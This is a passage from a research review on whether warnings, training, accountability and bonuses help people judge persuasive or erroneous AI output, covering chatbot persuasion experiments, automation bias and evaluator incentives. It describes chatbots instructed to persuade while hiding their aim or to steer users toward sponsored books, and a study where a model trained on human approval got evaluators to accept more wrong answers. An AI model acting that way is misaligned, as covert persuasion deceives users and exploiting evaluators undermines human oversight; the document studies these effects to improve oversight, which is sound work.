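The results on personal relevance are consistent with the result on argument strength. Without a warning, having a stake in an issue tends to help people tell strong arguments from weak ones, but a warning made people with a stake much harder to persuade. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that these people already think hard, and the warning turns this effort towards defending their own position. If they are right, a company that gave its raters both a stake and a warning might lose some of the benefit of the stake, because careful raters would argue against whatever they read.

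This risk may be smaller for raters than for the participants in these studies, who all disagreed with the message from the start and so had an opinion to defend. A rater who reads an explanation of how to work out the tax on a house sale often has no opinion about the answer. A warning might make her read more carefully, or it might make her distrust everything she reads. We cannot tell which from these studies, because Wood and Quinn left out messages on which people had no prior view.

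Knowles and Linn describe distrust and scrutiny as separate sides of resistance. A distrustful person wonders what the persuader wants and what the facts are. A person who scrutinises a proposal examines each point, and so accepts its strengths and exposes its weaknesses. Only scrutiny would help a rater reject wrong answers without also rejecting correct ones.

The invented rater accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If a warning only made her more distrustful, it would raise her acceptance threshold and leave her d′ at 1.1. With a rise of 0.38 standard deviations, the average effect in Wood and Quinn's second meta-analysis, she would accept about 68% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones. If four fifths of the answers were correct, her share of right judgements would fall from 76% to about 69%. These figures only indicate the likely size of the effect, because attitudes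 on a questionnaire differ from decisions to accept an answer.

Training may work better than a warning alone. Knowles and Linn describe research by Sagarin and Cialdini in which people learned to resist illegitimate sources and afterwards became more open to legitimate ones. They had apparently learned to tell the two kinds of source apart, since general scepticism would have made them harder to persuade in both cases. But a rater usually knows only that an AI system wrote the answer, so she would have to learn to recognise errors in the text itself.

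### Distraction and hurried judges

In three experiments, researchers gave some warned participants an unrelated task before the message, which kept them from thinking about what was coming. All three warnings announced the message's topic and position. Chen, Reardon, Rea and Moore ran two of the experiments in 1992, and Romero, Agnew and Insko ran the other in 1996. The table compares the warning's effect on people with and without the task.

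| Experiment | Warned, no distraction | Warned, then distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | −1.50 | 0.56 |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | −1.57 | 0.12 |
| Romero and colleagues, first experiment | −0.69 | 0.06 |

Without the task, the warning produced strong resistance. With it, warned participants were on average slightly less resistant than people who had received no warning, though the effect was not reliably different from zero (d = 0.20). Resistance therefore seems to have depended on thinking between the warning and the message. Agreement before a message still occurs when people are distracted, which supports Wood and Quinn's view that agreement takes little thought and resistance takes a good deal.

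The result comes from few participants, with 20, 40 and 21 people in the three distracted groups. The two experiments by Chen and colleagues also found the most resistance of any in the meta-analysis, far above the average, so the contrast may be smaller elsewhere.

Three further studies, from the 1960s and 1970s, gave people a short questionnaire after the warning and delivered the message 5 to 10 minutes later. On average the warning again had almost no effect (d = 0.05), but the results varied widely. In Hass and Grady's 1975 study, warned people still resisted strongly (−0.76). In Apsler and Sears's 1968 experiment, the effect depended on personal relevance. The warning made participants with little at stake much easier to persuade (1.13) but had no reliable effect on those with more at stake (−0.17). Each of these groups had only 20 people, but the result is still a reason for caution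 about warning raters, since a rater working through a queue can fairly be described as distracted and having little at stake.

Raters who work quickly are in a similar position to the distracted participants. Suppose a rater reads in her instructions that some answers are deceptive, and then judges 40 answers on different subjects at three minutes each. She cannot prepare objections when she reads the warning, because she does not know what the answers will claim. When each answer appears, she is still thinking about the previous one. The warning can only help by changing how she reads each answer, and hurry limits that too. Valli and Nai (2022) cite research showing that counterarguing works best when people are motivated and able to think about a message.

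This goes beyond what the experiments tested, because participants were distracted before the message and could then attend to it normally. The distracted participants also all knew the topic and position in advance. None of the three experiments tested whether distraction weakens a warning about only the intent to persuade, which is the kind a company could most easily attach to every answer.

Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the message was due within 15 minutes of the warning, so their results cannot show how long a warning lasts, or whether one given during a rater's training still affects her weeks later. Repeating the warning with every answer would solve that problem, but raters might soon stop noticing it.

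Wood and Quinn suggest that a warning would work best if it reached people while they were thinking about the topic and urged them to think the issue through, instead of only alerting them. Quinn and Wood add that people should receive it without distractions. Raters could meet these conditions if they saw the question before the answer and had a minute to work out what a correct answer would have to contain. They could then check the answer against something specific, and might be able to reject it for a better reason than general suspicion.

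## Warnings before conversations with persuasive AI systems

The experiments that Wood and Quinn combined used fixed messages, which could not respond to the audience. A chatbot can answer an objection as soon as a person raises it, and it can usually draw on more facts than the person can. Researchers have recently tested whether a warning still protects people in such a conversation, and two of their results seem to conflict. A short warning halved the influence of chatbots on Americans' political views. But a chatbot persuaded people who believed in conspiracy theories almost as much when they knew that it would try to change their minds as when they did not.

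### Political opinions and conspiracy theories

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, report two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Participants rated their view on a political topic from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for at least three exchanges, and rated their view again. Orchinik and Rand instructed the chatbot to argue against the participant's first view, or in a random direction if that view was between 40 and 60. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5.

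Some participants first read a four-sentence warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. These participants' views changed 48% less than those of participants who weren't warned (95% interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, another group was also told which way the chatbot would argue, but the extra information made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced the change in views by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. Wood and Quinn had also found that the content of a warning mattered little.

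The size of the reduction is less certain than the interval suggests. Unwarned participants moved 8.4 points on average, and the warning reduced this by 2.1 points when Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages. That is closer to a quarter than a half, though the two averages probably weight the two experiments differently. However, some of the movement was probably not persuasion. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, which would look like persuasion here because the chatbot always pushed people with extreme views towards the other side. A warning cannot stop this drift, so it may have prevented a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentage implies.

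In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 US adults each described a theory they found convincing, and OpenAI's GPT-4 summarised it in a sentence. Participants rated this sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after a three-round chat in which GPT-4 argued against the theory. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the baseline group of 333 people. It fell by 9.1 points among another 132 people who were told beforehand, in one additional sentence, that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. This difference could easily be due to chance.

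Costello and colleagues also changed other features of the conversation, one at a time. Halving the length of the chatbot's responses did not detectably weaken its effect, and neither did instructing it to inform people instead of persuading them. The effect detectably weakened only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, and belief then fell by just 3.8 points. They conclude that the chatbot changes minds mainly by supplying relevant facts and arguments.

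This could explain why knowing the chatbot's aim made so little difference. For example, the chatbot claimed that the flag on the Moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. Someone who knows that the chatbot wants to change their mind can still see that a rod would make a flag look as if it were flying. As long as they believe there was a rod, the chatbot's motives don't make the argument any weaker.

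### How far the results conflict

Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more between a group and the baseline. They could therefore have missed a 48% reduction in the baseline effect, which would be 5.2 points. They estimated that the warning reduced the effect by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 2.5. That interval includes a 5.2-point reduction, though near its edge, so the data from these 132 people alone cannot show that the warning failed.

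A second group in the same experiment, of 131 people, also received a kind of forewarning: they read that they would debate the AI and that each side would try to persuade the other. Their belief fell by 11.9 points, slightly more than in the baseline group. A rough calculation from the published intervals, pooling the two forewarned groups, suggests that forewarning reduced the AI's effect by about 0.6 points. The largest plausible reduction is about 4 points, a little over a third of the baseline effect. Expecting a debate may differ from receiving a warning in other ways, such as making people pay more attention. Still, the combined results suggest that forewarning reduced persuasion less among believers in conspiracy theories than among people discussing politics.

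One possible reason is the wording. Costello and colleagues told participants only the AI's aim, while Orchinik and Rand told theirs that the AI's information might be inaccurate or one-sided, which is a reason to discount the evidence itself. Costello and colleagues also described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental" in the same paragraph. A single sentence about persuasion may have had little effect next to that assurance.

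*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tests part of this explanation in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Each participant talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues on which AI persuasion had worked well in earlier research. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with instructions to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing its aim. One group saw no notice. A second saw a label stating that the content was AI-generated, modelled on the disclosure that the EU's AI Act has required of chatbots since August 2026. A third saw the same label and a notice that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. This notice named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its aim.

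Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, by 13.1 with the label and by 6.3 with the full notice. The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants knew that they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

The full notice did not mention inaccurate or biased information, so a warning can halve persuasion without mentioning either. But the notice contained much more than a statement of intent. Participants had to stay on its page for at least 10 seconds, and a banner repeated the main point throughout the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of the notice reduced persuasion. Costello and colleagues' warning may have been too easy to overlook.

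### A prominent warning that had little effect

A conspicuous warning can also fail, as a shopping experiment shows. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so about 20% of people choosing blindly would have picked one. Among participants who used an ordinary search page that placed these books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to steer people towards them.

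Another group learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues observed a reduction of 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. If the warning had halved the chatbot's influence, the share would have fallen by about 20 points. Participants who were warned were better at naming the promoted books after the task, but their average score was only 35.1%, compared with 17.9% without the warning.

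The researchers then offered participants a dollar in place of the book, once before and once after explaining the experiment. After the explanation, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, whether or not they had seen the labels. Participants who had seen the labels thus reacted as if the explanation were news to them, perhaps because they had not connected the labels to the chatbot's advice.

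The table compares the experiments by how much each notice reduced the chatbot's influence. For the books, influence means the share of people who chose a sponsored book minus the 20% expected by chance.

| Experiment | What people judged | What they learned beforehand | Reduction in influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Political opinions | AI models may manipulate and select evidence | 48% |
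| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Policy opinions | This chatbot's aim and instructions | 50% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Policy opinions | Only that it was an AI | None |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | This AI's aim | 16%, possibly chance |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which book to choose | The chatbot promotes some books, which carry labels | 14%, possibly chance |

Differences between the AI models are unlikely to explain this pattern. Warnings reduced the influence of three models on political opinions, and Salvi and colleagues found no reliable differences among the five models they used. Differences between the samples do not explain it well either, since Orchinik and Rand and Costello and colleagues both recruited Americans through the same company, CloudResearch. The believers in conspiracy theories were unusually sure of their beliefs at the start, at about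 80 points out of 100. But on Wood and Quinn's account, people with a firm view should be especially quick to use a warning to defend it, and these people were not.

The explanation that best fits these results is that a warning's effect depends on what people are judging. On a political question with reasonable arguments on both sides, someone who learns that a speaker presents only one side has good reason to hold back from agreeing, even if every fact is true. By contrast, a specific fact may be enough to show that a belief is false, and a reader who likes the sound of a novel loses little by choosing it even if it is promoted. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. But none of these experiments tested the same warning in conversations about politics and conversations about facts, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

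### What warned people did differently

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants afterwards whether they had looked for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, argued against it in their heads or thought of contradicting information. Those who had seen the full notice reported doing this more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. Reactance explains this pattern less well than the idea that warnings make people argue back. But the researchers asked these questions after measuring attitudes, so participants who had resisted persuasion may have described themselves as more critical for that reason.

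The result is more promising for raters than the older research in one respect. In Wood and Quinn's analysis, warnings worked mainly on topics that mattered personally to the audience. The British participants rated the importance of their issue at only about 43 out of 100, yet the warning halved persuasion, and its effect did not depend on whether they supported the policy at the start. A warning may therefore work on people who have no strong stake or opposing view. They may still need some knowledge of the subject. Most adults can think of an objection to a tax policy, but a rater may not know enough to object to an unfamiliar medical claim.

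### Resistance to right and wrong answers

None of these experiments shows whether warnings help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The political questions had no correct answers. Most of the conspiracy theories could be judged true or false, but the chatbot always argued against the participant's theory, so it was usually right and a more effective warning would have protected false beliefs. The two results together do not show that warned people reject wrong answers and still accept sound corrections, because the political arguments were one-sided rather than wrong, and neither experiment had the AI argue for the correct answer with some participants and for a wrong answer to the same question with others.

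Orchinik and Rand take some comfort in their warning not significantly reducing general trust in generative AI, which fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 compared with the unwarned group. They call for research on how to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical. General trust is a weak test of discernment, because a participant might trust chatbots as much as ever and still have discounted everything this one told her, including what was true. In the British experiment, people who saw the full notice liked the chatbot less and thought the campaign behind it deserved harsher penalties. They were reacting to the source, and someone who distrusts a source may discount its good arguments as well as its bad ones.

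Training might do better, because it can teach people how persuasive text is produced. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers and choose between two answers to earn a reward. Along the way, they see how models come to use emotional appeals and personalisation. The 274 American participants either played the game or watched a video on the history of AI, then talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without any cause, or recommended hotels and promoted some of them.

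People who played the game had 42% lower odds of giving in to the chatbot than people who watched the video. If half of those who watched the video had given in, about 37% of those who played would have. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 1% to 66%, and participants knew they would not lose real money. Fan and colleagues also found that neither trust in AI nor the players' higher scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI explained the effect, so it is unclear what the game taught them that mattered.

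The game reduced persuasion both for the charity and for the request without a cause, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have built a general resistance. There is slight evidence that players also learned to tell the two apart. Among those who agreed to pay, players offered more than non-players to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). But these comparisons involve few people and leave out everyone who refused. Sagarin and Cialdini's training with legitimate and illegitimate sources remains the better evidence that people can learn to distinguish them.

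### Advisers that argue for wrong answers

Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) come closer to a rater's task, because every question had a correct answer. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time.

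Participants received a mild caution that they would talk with "an advisor" who might not always be correct, and that they should think critically about the information. They were not told that the advisor was an AI or that it had been instructed to defend an assigned answer. Because everyone received the caution, the experiments cannot show what effect it had, but many participants were still persuaded despite it. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback on answers, 89% of participants adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation when the advisor had been wrong in all four earlier ones, compared with 90% when it had always been right.

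Participants were much better at telling reliable advisers from unreliable ones when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first experiment, which gave this feedback, 95% adopted the final answer of an adviser that had always been right, and 61% adopted the final answer of one that had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues confirmed the difference in a third experiment, which randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. At the end, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a question that participants had already answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, it persuaded 67% of participants if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

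People can use a record of past errors as a peripheral cue, without examining the argument itself. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. Feedback taught them to ignore bad hints too. When a source had been right before, 25% followed its hint, compared with 6% when it had been wrong. A record of frequent errors would mainly make a rater more reluctant to accept any answer, because it does not show which answers are wrong.

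Jones and colleagues also report how often people accepted correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, which is enough to calculate d′, the measure of discrimination. The shares in the table come from conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant. The comparison with human advisers comes from the fourth experiment, in which the AI adviser was OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Adviser and question | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
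|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first conversation, question the participant felt sure of (experiments 1 and 2) | 84% | 57% | 0.8 |
| AI, last conversation, question the participant felt unsure of (experiment 1) | 76% | 82% | −0.2 |
| AI, last conversation, question the participant felt sure of (experiment 4) | 78% | 63% | 0.4 |
| Another participant, last conversation, question felt sure of (experiment 4) | 65% | 33% | 0.8 |

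When participants were unsure of their own answer, they accepted wrong advice as readily as correct advice (the small negative d′ could be due to chance). When they felt sure, they were somewhat better at telling the two apart, even though half of the answers they felt sure of were wrong. People apparently need some grasp of a question before a conversation can help them find the error. The AI persuaded people more often than other participants did (83% against 65%). In the table, people also appear worse at telling when the AI was wrong, but that difference is not statistically reliable.

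Participants who received feedback noticed that a bad adviser was often wrong, but they could not tell why. They thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to be following instructions to mislead them. A warning could tell people the reason, as the full notice in the British experiment did, but Jones and colleagues did not test one.

Raters would also see the same warning many times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their warning may become less effective as people get used to it, and their participants had only one conversation each. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants had five conversations after a single caution. Their acceptance of the advice was high from the start and did not change systematically from one conversation to the next, whereas it should have risen if the caution had protected them at first and then worn off.

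## Bonuses and accountability for people who check AI output

A company that pays people to check a machine's output can warn them that the machine may be wrong, pay extra for correct judgements, or tell them that they will have to explain their work. Researchers tested accountability on people monitoring automated instruments long before chatbots existed, and have since tested bonuses on people judging AI output. The results vary, and the best explanation is that the errors in some studies were easier for a motivated person to find than those in others.

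### Following a machine against the evidence

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots, call it automation bias when people let an automated system's signals replace their own search for information. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, the machine's advice is then a peripheral cue. People make omission errors when they miss a problem that the machine failed to report. They make commission errors, a form of overreliance, when they follow a wrong instruction although better information was available. People can also err by rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice (discrimination) and to act on the difference.

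Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how large the problem can be. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that all the other instruments were always right. The aid gave correct advice on 88 of 100 events, failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

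The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, so they did not think it was infallible.

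The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, against 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 on the ordinary events and lost about six on the others. But a student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so human supervision added less than one correct response in a hundred. A company that asks raters to check an AI system's judgements could likewise get good overall accuracy with almost no independent checking.

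Divided attention probably contributed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, reports that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete for their attention. The students' joystick task ran continuously, and they had to look away from it to check the gauges.

### Answering for accuracy or for speed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave people an imperfect aid in the same kind of simulation and told some of them that they would have to answer for how they did. People who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for narrower parts of the job, such as how fast they responded, did not help in the same way.

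Someone who must justify her response time has little reason to stop and compare the aid's instruction with a gauge. Raters are often held accountable for speed as well as accuracy. If a company tells them that it reviews their judgements but only questions them about how many answers they finish in an hour, it is holding them accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and commission errors partly to failing to take the other information into account and partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was better than one's own. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, similarly distinguish a weak form of the bias, which resembles complacency, from a strong form, in which people follow the machine despite contrary evidence that they know about. Having to justify themselves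 should help people most with the weak form, because it gives them a reason to look at the evidence. People who have looked and still trust the machine over their own judgement can justify their decision by saying that the machine is usually right.

Pilots did not respond to accountability as the students did. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and varied how accountable the pilots were. This made no significant difference to performance. But when the researchers sorted the pilots afterwards by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had double-checked it more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable made them check more, because the pilots weren't assigned to feel this way,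 and those who checked more may have described themselves as accountable for that reason. Pilots are also responsible for their passengers' lives every working day, so an experimenter's questions may have added little to the accountability they already felt.

The closest thing to a replication with students is a simulated combat experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017). Fifty-two undergraduates looked for targets with the help of an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, except among students who were accountable for their work. We would expect this if accountable students checked the aid's advice and the others accepted it without checking. However, each of the four combinations of conditions had only about 13 students.

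Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reviewed research on accountability among people who work with automation and found only the experiments of 2000 and 2017. He then ran his own, in which 40 people played a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared with the partner, but the task had no machine errors for players to catch. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, since most of the experiments are short. This matters for raters because they may do the same work for months.

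Automated help may also weaken the sense of responsibility that accountability depends on. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of staff selection with AI, describes how people who share a task with an automatic system can feel less responsible for it, as they do when they share it with colleagues. Petty, Harkins and Williams found that people think less about a text when they believe many others are also judging it. If a machine counts as one of the others, a rater who sees an AI system's verdict beside each answer may think less about it, even when she is the only human judge. This extrapolates from groups of people to a person and a machine.

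### Money in place of a personal stake

A bonus is the closest a company can come to giving its raters a personal stake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies of online workers, which had mixed results. Some found that performance pay made workers more engaged, others found no effect, and higher fixed pay did not consistently improve the quality of their labels.

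Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a clearer benefit in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was and how hard the AI's explanation was to follow. In the fourth experiment, participants who could earn a larger reward relied less on the AI when it was wrong.

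Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh the costs and benefits of checking and rely on the AI when checking isn't worth it, so overreliance is partly a choice and not a fixed weakness of human thinking. A simple inequality captures the idea. Checking pays when

(P − R) × B > C

where P is the chance of being right after checking, R is the chance of being right by just accepting the AI's answer, B is the reward for a right answer, and C is what the checking costs in time and effort. Suppose that a check takes five pence worth of a rater's time and always reveals the truth. If the AI is wrong one time in three, any reward above 15 pence per answer makes the check worthwhile. If it is wrong six times in a hundred, like Skitka's aid, the reward has to exceed 83 pence. The better the AI system, the more a company has to pay to have its remaining errors found.

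People do not calculate like this for every answer, so the inequality is only a rough guide. The students in Skitka's simulation, for example, thought the aid was wrong almost one time in five and could check it at a glance, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Beck and colleagues tested a bonus on a task much closer to a rater's. They had 2,784 online workers in the United States check figures for greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, one at a time, with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and was asked whether it was correct. (Scopes are the categories in which companies report emissions.) The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, and they knew which were wrong because experts had already established the correct values. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and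 the AI's figure was wrong in four of them.

Everyone received £1.95. Half of the participants also learned, just before they began, that the most accurate 10% would earn another £0.75. The researchers also varied whether participants who marked a figure as wrong had to type in the correct value as well, and whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong.

The bonus did not make participants more accurate. When they could earn it, they marked slightly more figures as wrong, including correct ones, but the difference was too small to matter.

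Participants who had to type in a correct value did mark fewer figures as wrong, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. This looks like a change in the acceptance threshold. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and Beck and colleagues found no difference once they accounted for participants' characteristics. They describe the tendency to avoid the extra work as weak, but it matters for accountability because a company that asks raters to write an explanation only when they reject an answer gives them a small reason to accept it.

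Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no difference to how participants judged the rest. Participants received no feedback on their first three judgements. The result agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that people talking with advisers learned to distrust a bad source only when they received feedback.

### Why the maze and the emissions tables gave different results

The size of the bonus is one possible reason. Participants spent about 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others, or about nine minutes in all, not counting the instructions. They were paid £1.95 for that time. At the same rate, the £0.75 bonus would pay for about three and a half more minutes, or some 20 seconds per table. But only one participant in ten could win it, so for someone with an average chance it was worth 7.5 pence, enough for about two more seconds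 per table. Beck and colleagues suggest that the sum may have been too low or seemed out of reach.

A contest also differs from a payment for each correct answer because people who expect to finish in the middle of the field, or who are sure of winning, have no reason to try harder. The null result is therefore weak evidence about what a larger reward for every correct judgement would do.

Beck and colleagues also suspect that the participants were already doing their best, which would have left little extra effort for a bonus to bring out. Some participants wrote to the researchers about how much they cared about the task, and participants spent longer on each screen than expected. Accuracy also varied a great deal from table to table, which would not happen if people had been clicking through without reading.

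The kind of error may matter more than either. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that were visible only to someone who understood the rules about which emissions count, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. In another table, from BlackBerry, the AI's figure was correct but could look wrong to anyone who did not know that companies calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

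Anyone can test a proposed route through a maze by tracing it to the exit. This takes only time, and a larger reward can persuade people to spend it. But an extra 20 seconds with a table does not teach a person accounting rules that she did not grasp in the tutorial. The time that participants spent was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation below .04), although those who took longer did somewhat better once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences.

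Beck and colleagues found that participants who had expressed a more negative view of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They call these attitudes the strongest predictor of success. But four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, so suspicion was likely to help. A participant who rejected every figure without reading it would have scored 57%, not far below the 66% to 68% that people achieved. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which would lower their accuracy more where most of the AI's answers are right.

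### A bonus for agreeing with the machine

When people are less accurate than the AI system they are checking, a reward for accuracy can work against a company's purpose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, show how this could happen, though they did not test a bonus. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to decide whether a tutor's praise for a student followed guidelines for effective praise, such as mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Three experienced people had decided which responses were effective. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled each response and, in some conditions, explained the label with text, highlighted phrases or both. Of every 20 labels, 16 were right.

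Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored 80%. The tutors and the online workers scored between 70% and 77% in every condition, so anyone who wanted to earn a bonus for accuracy would have done better to copy GPT-4's label than to judge for themselves. The company would then have paid for human judgements but received GPT-4's, including its errors.

The figures that Chen and colleagues report are also enough to estimate discrimination. They include the share of wrong AI labels that people agreed with. Since one label in five was wrong, the share of correct labels that people agreed with can be calculated from their overall accuracy. For the rows where people saw no label, the table shows how often their own answers happened to match the hidden label.

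| Who judged, and what they saw | Agreed with correct AI labels | Agreed with wrong AI labels | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no label | 75% | 52% | 0.6 |
| Online workers, no label | 78% | 54% | 0.7 |
| Tutors, label only | 79% | 66% | 0.4 |
| Online workers, label only | 87% | 76% | 0.4 |
| Tutors, label with text and highlights | 84% | 72% | 0.4 |
| Online workers, label with text and highlights | 92% | 84% | 0.4 |

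People who saw a label agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement further. People spent 10 to 13 seconds on a response when they saw an explanation as well as a label, compared with about 6 or 7 seconds when they saw only a label, but they were no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The tutors accepted fewer labels, both right and wrong, than the online workers did, which made them less accurate overall because most labels were right. Their experience seems to have made them more reluctant to accept labels but no better at judging which were right.

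The fall in d′ between the rows without a label and the others is uncertain, because each person saw only four wrong labels per condition. It is clearer that people working alone got about half of these four cases wrong, as they would by guessing. Most of them would have had no sound objection to the AI's label even if they had tried to think of one. These results may understate their ability, because people who answer in 7 seconds may do better if they slow down. The cases GPT-4 got wrong may also include some on which experts would disagree, since the two tutors who first labelled the responses did not always agree.

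Another experiment had a similar result when people tried to improve an AI system's labels instead of just accepting or rejecting them. In *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025), 20 people repeatedly rewrote their instructions to a language model so that it would label the sentiment of tweets more accurately, with no correct labels to compare against. After at least four rounds, only nine had better labels than they started with. He and colleagues also expect explanations to help little in this kind of work, because reading a short text and then checking the model's reasons usually takes more effort than reading the text and deciding for oneself. Explanations would then increase C in the inequality.

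### Willing checkers who could not find the error

In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, paying evaluators more for correct judgements did not stop them from accepting many more wrong answers once the model had been trained on human approval.

Evaluators had at most three minutes for each answer about a passage. The passages came from a collection whose texts average about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 4,000 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. An evaluator could look up an answer's quotations but could not rule out contrary evidence elsewhere in the passage, so this check would not catch cherry-picking. More pay would not have helped an evaluator who was already using all her time, but a longer limit might have.

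The result of each experiment in the table depended on whether checking could make a person more likely to be right, which would make P greater than R in the inequality. If checking doesn't help, P − R is zero, and no bonus is large enough to make it worthwhile.

| Experiment | How people could check | Why they might want to | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Glance at other instruments | They had to answer for accuracy or overall performance | Fewer errors |
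| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Trace a route through a maze | A larger reward | Less overreliance |
| Beck and colleagues | Compare a figure with a table, sometimes using accounting rules | £0.75 for the best tenth | No meaningful change |
| Wen and colleagues | Search a long passage in three minutes, or test a program in ten | More pay for correct judgements | More wrong answers accepted after the AI's training |

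The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in many ways besides the ease of checking, and nobody has varied both the size of a bonus and the difficulty of the check in one experiment with a modern AI system. Wen and colleagues did not vary pay, so their evaluators might have accepted more of the wrong answers if they had not been paid.

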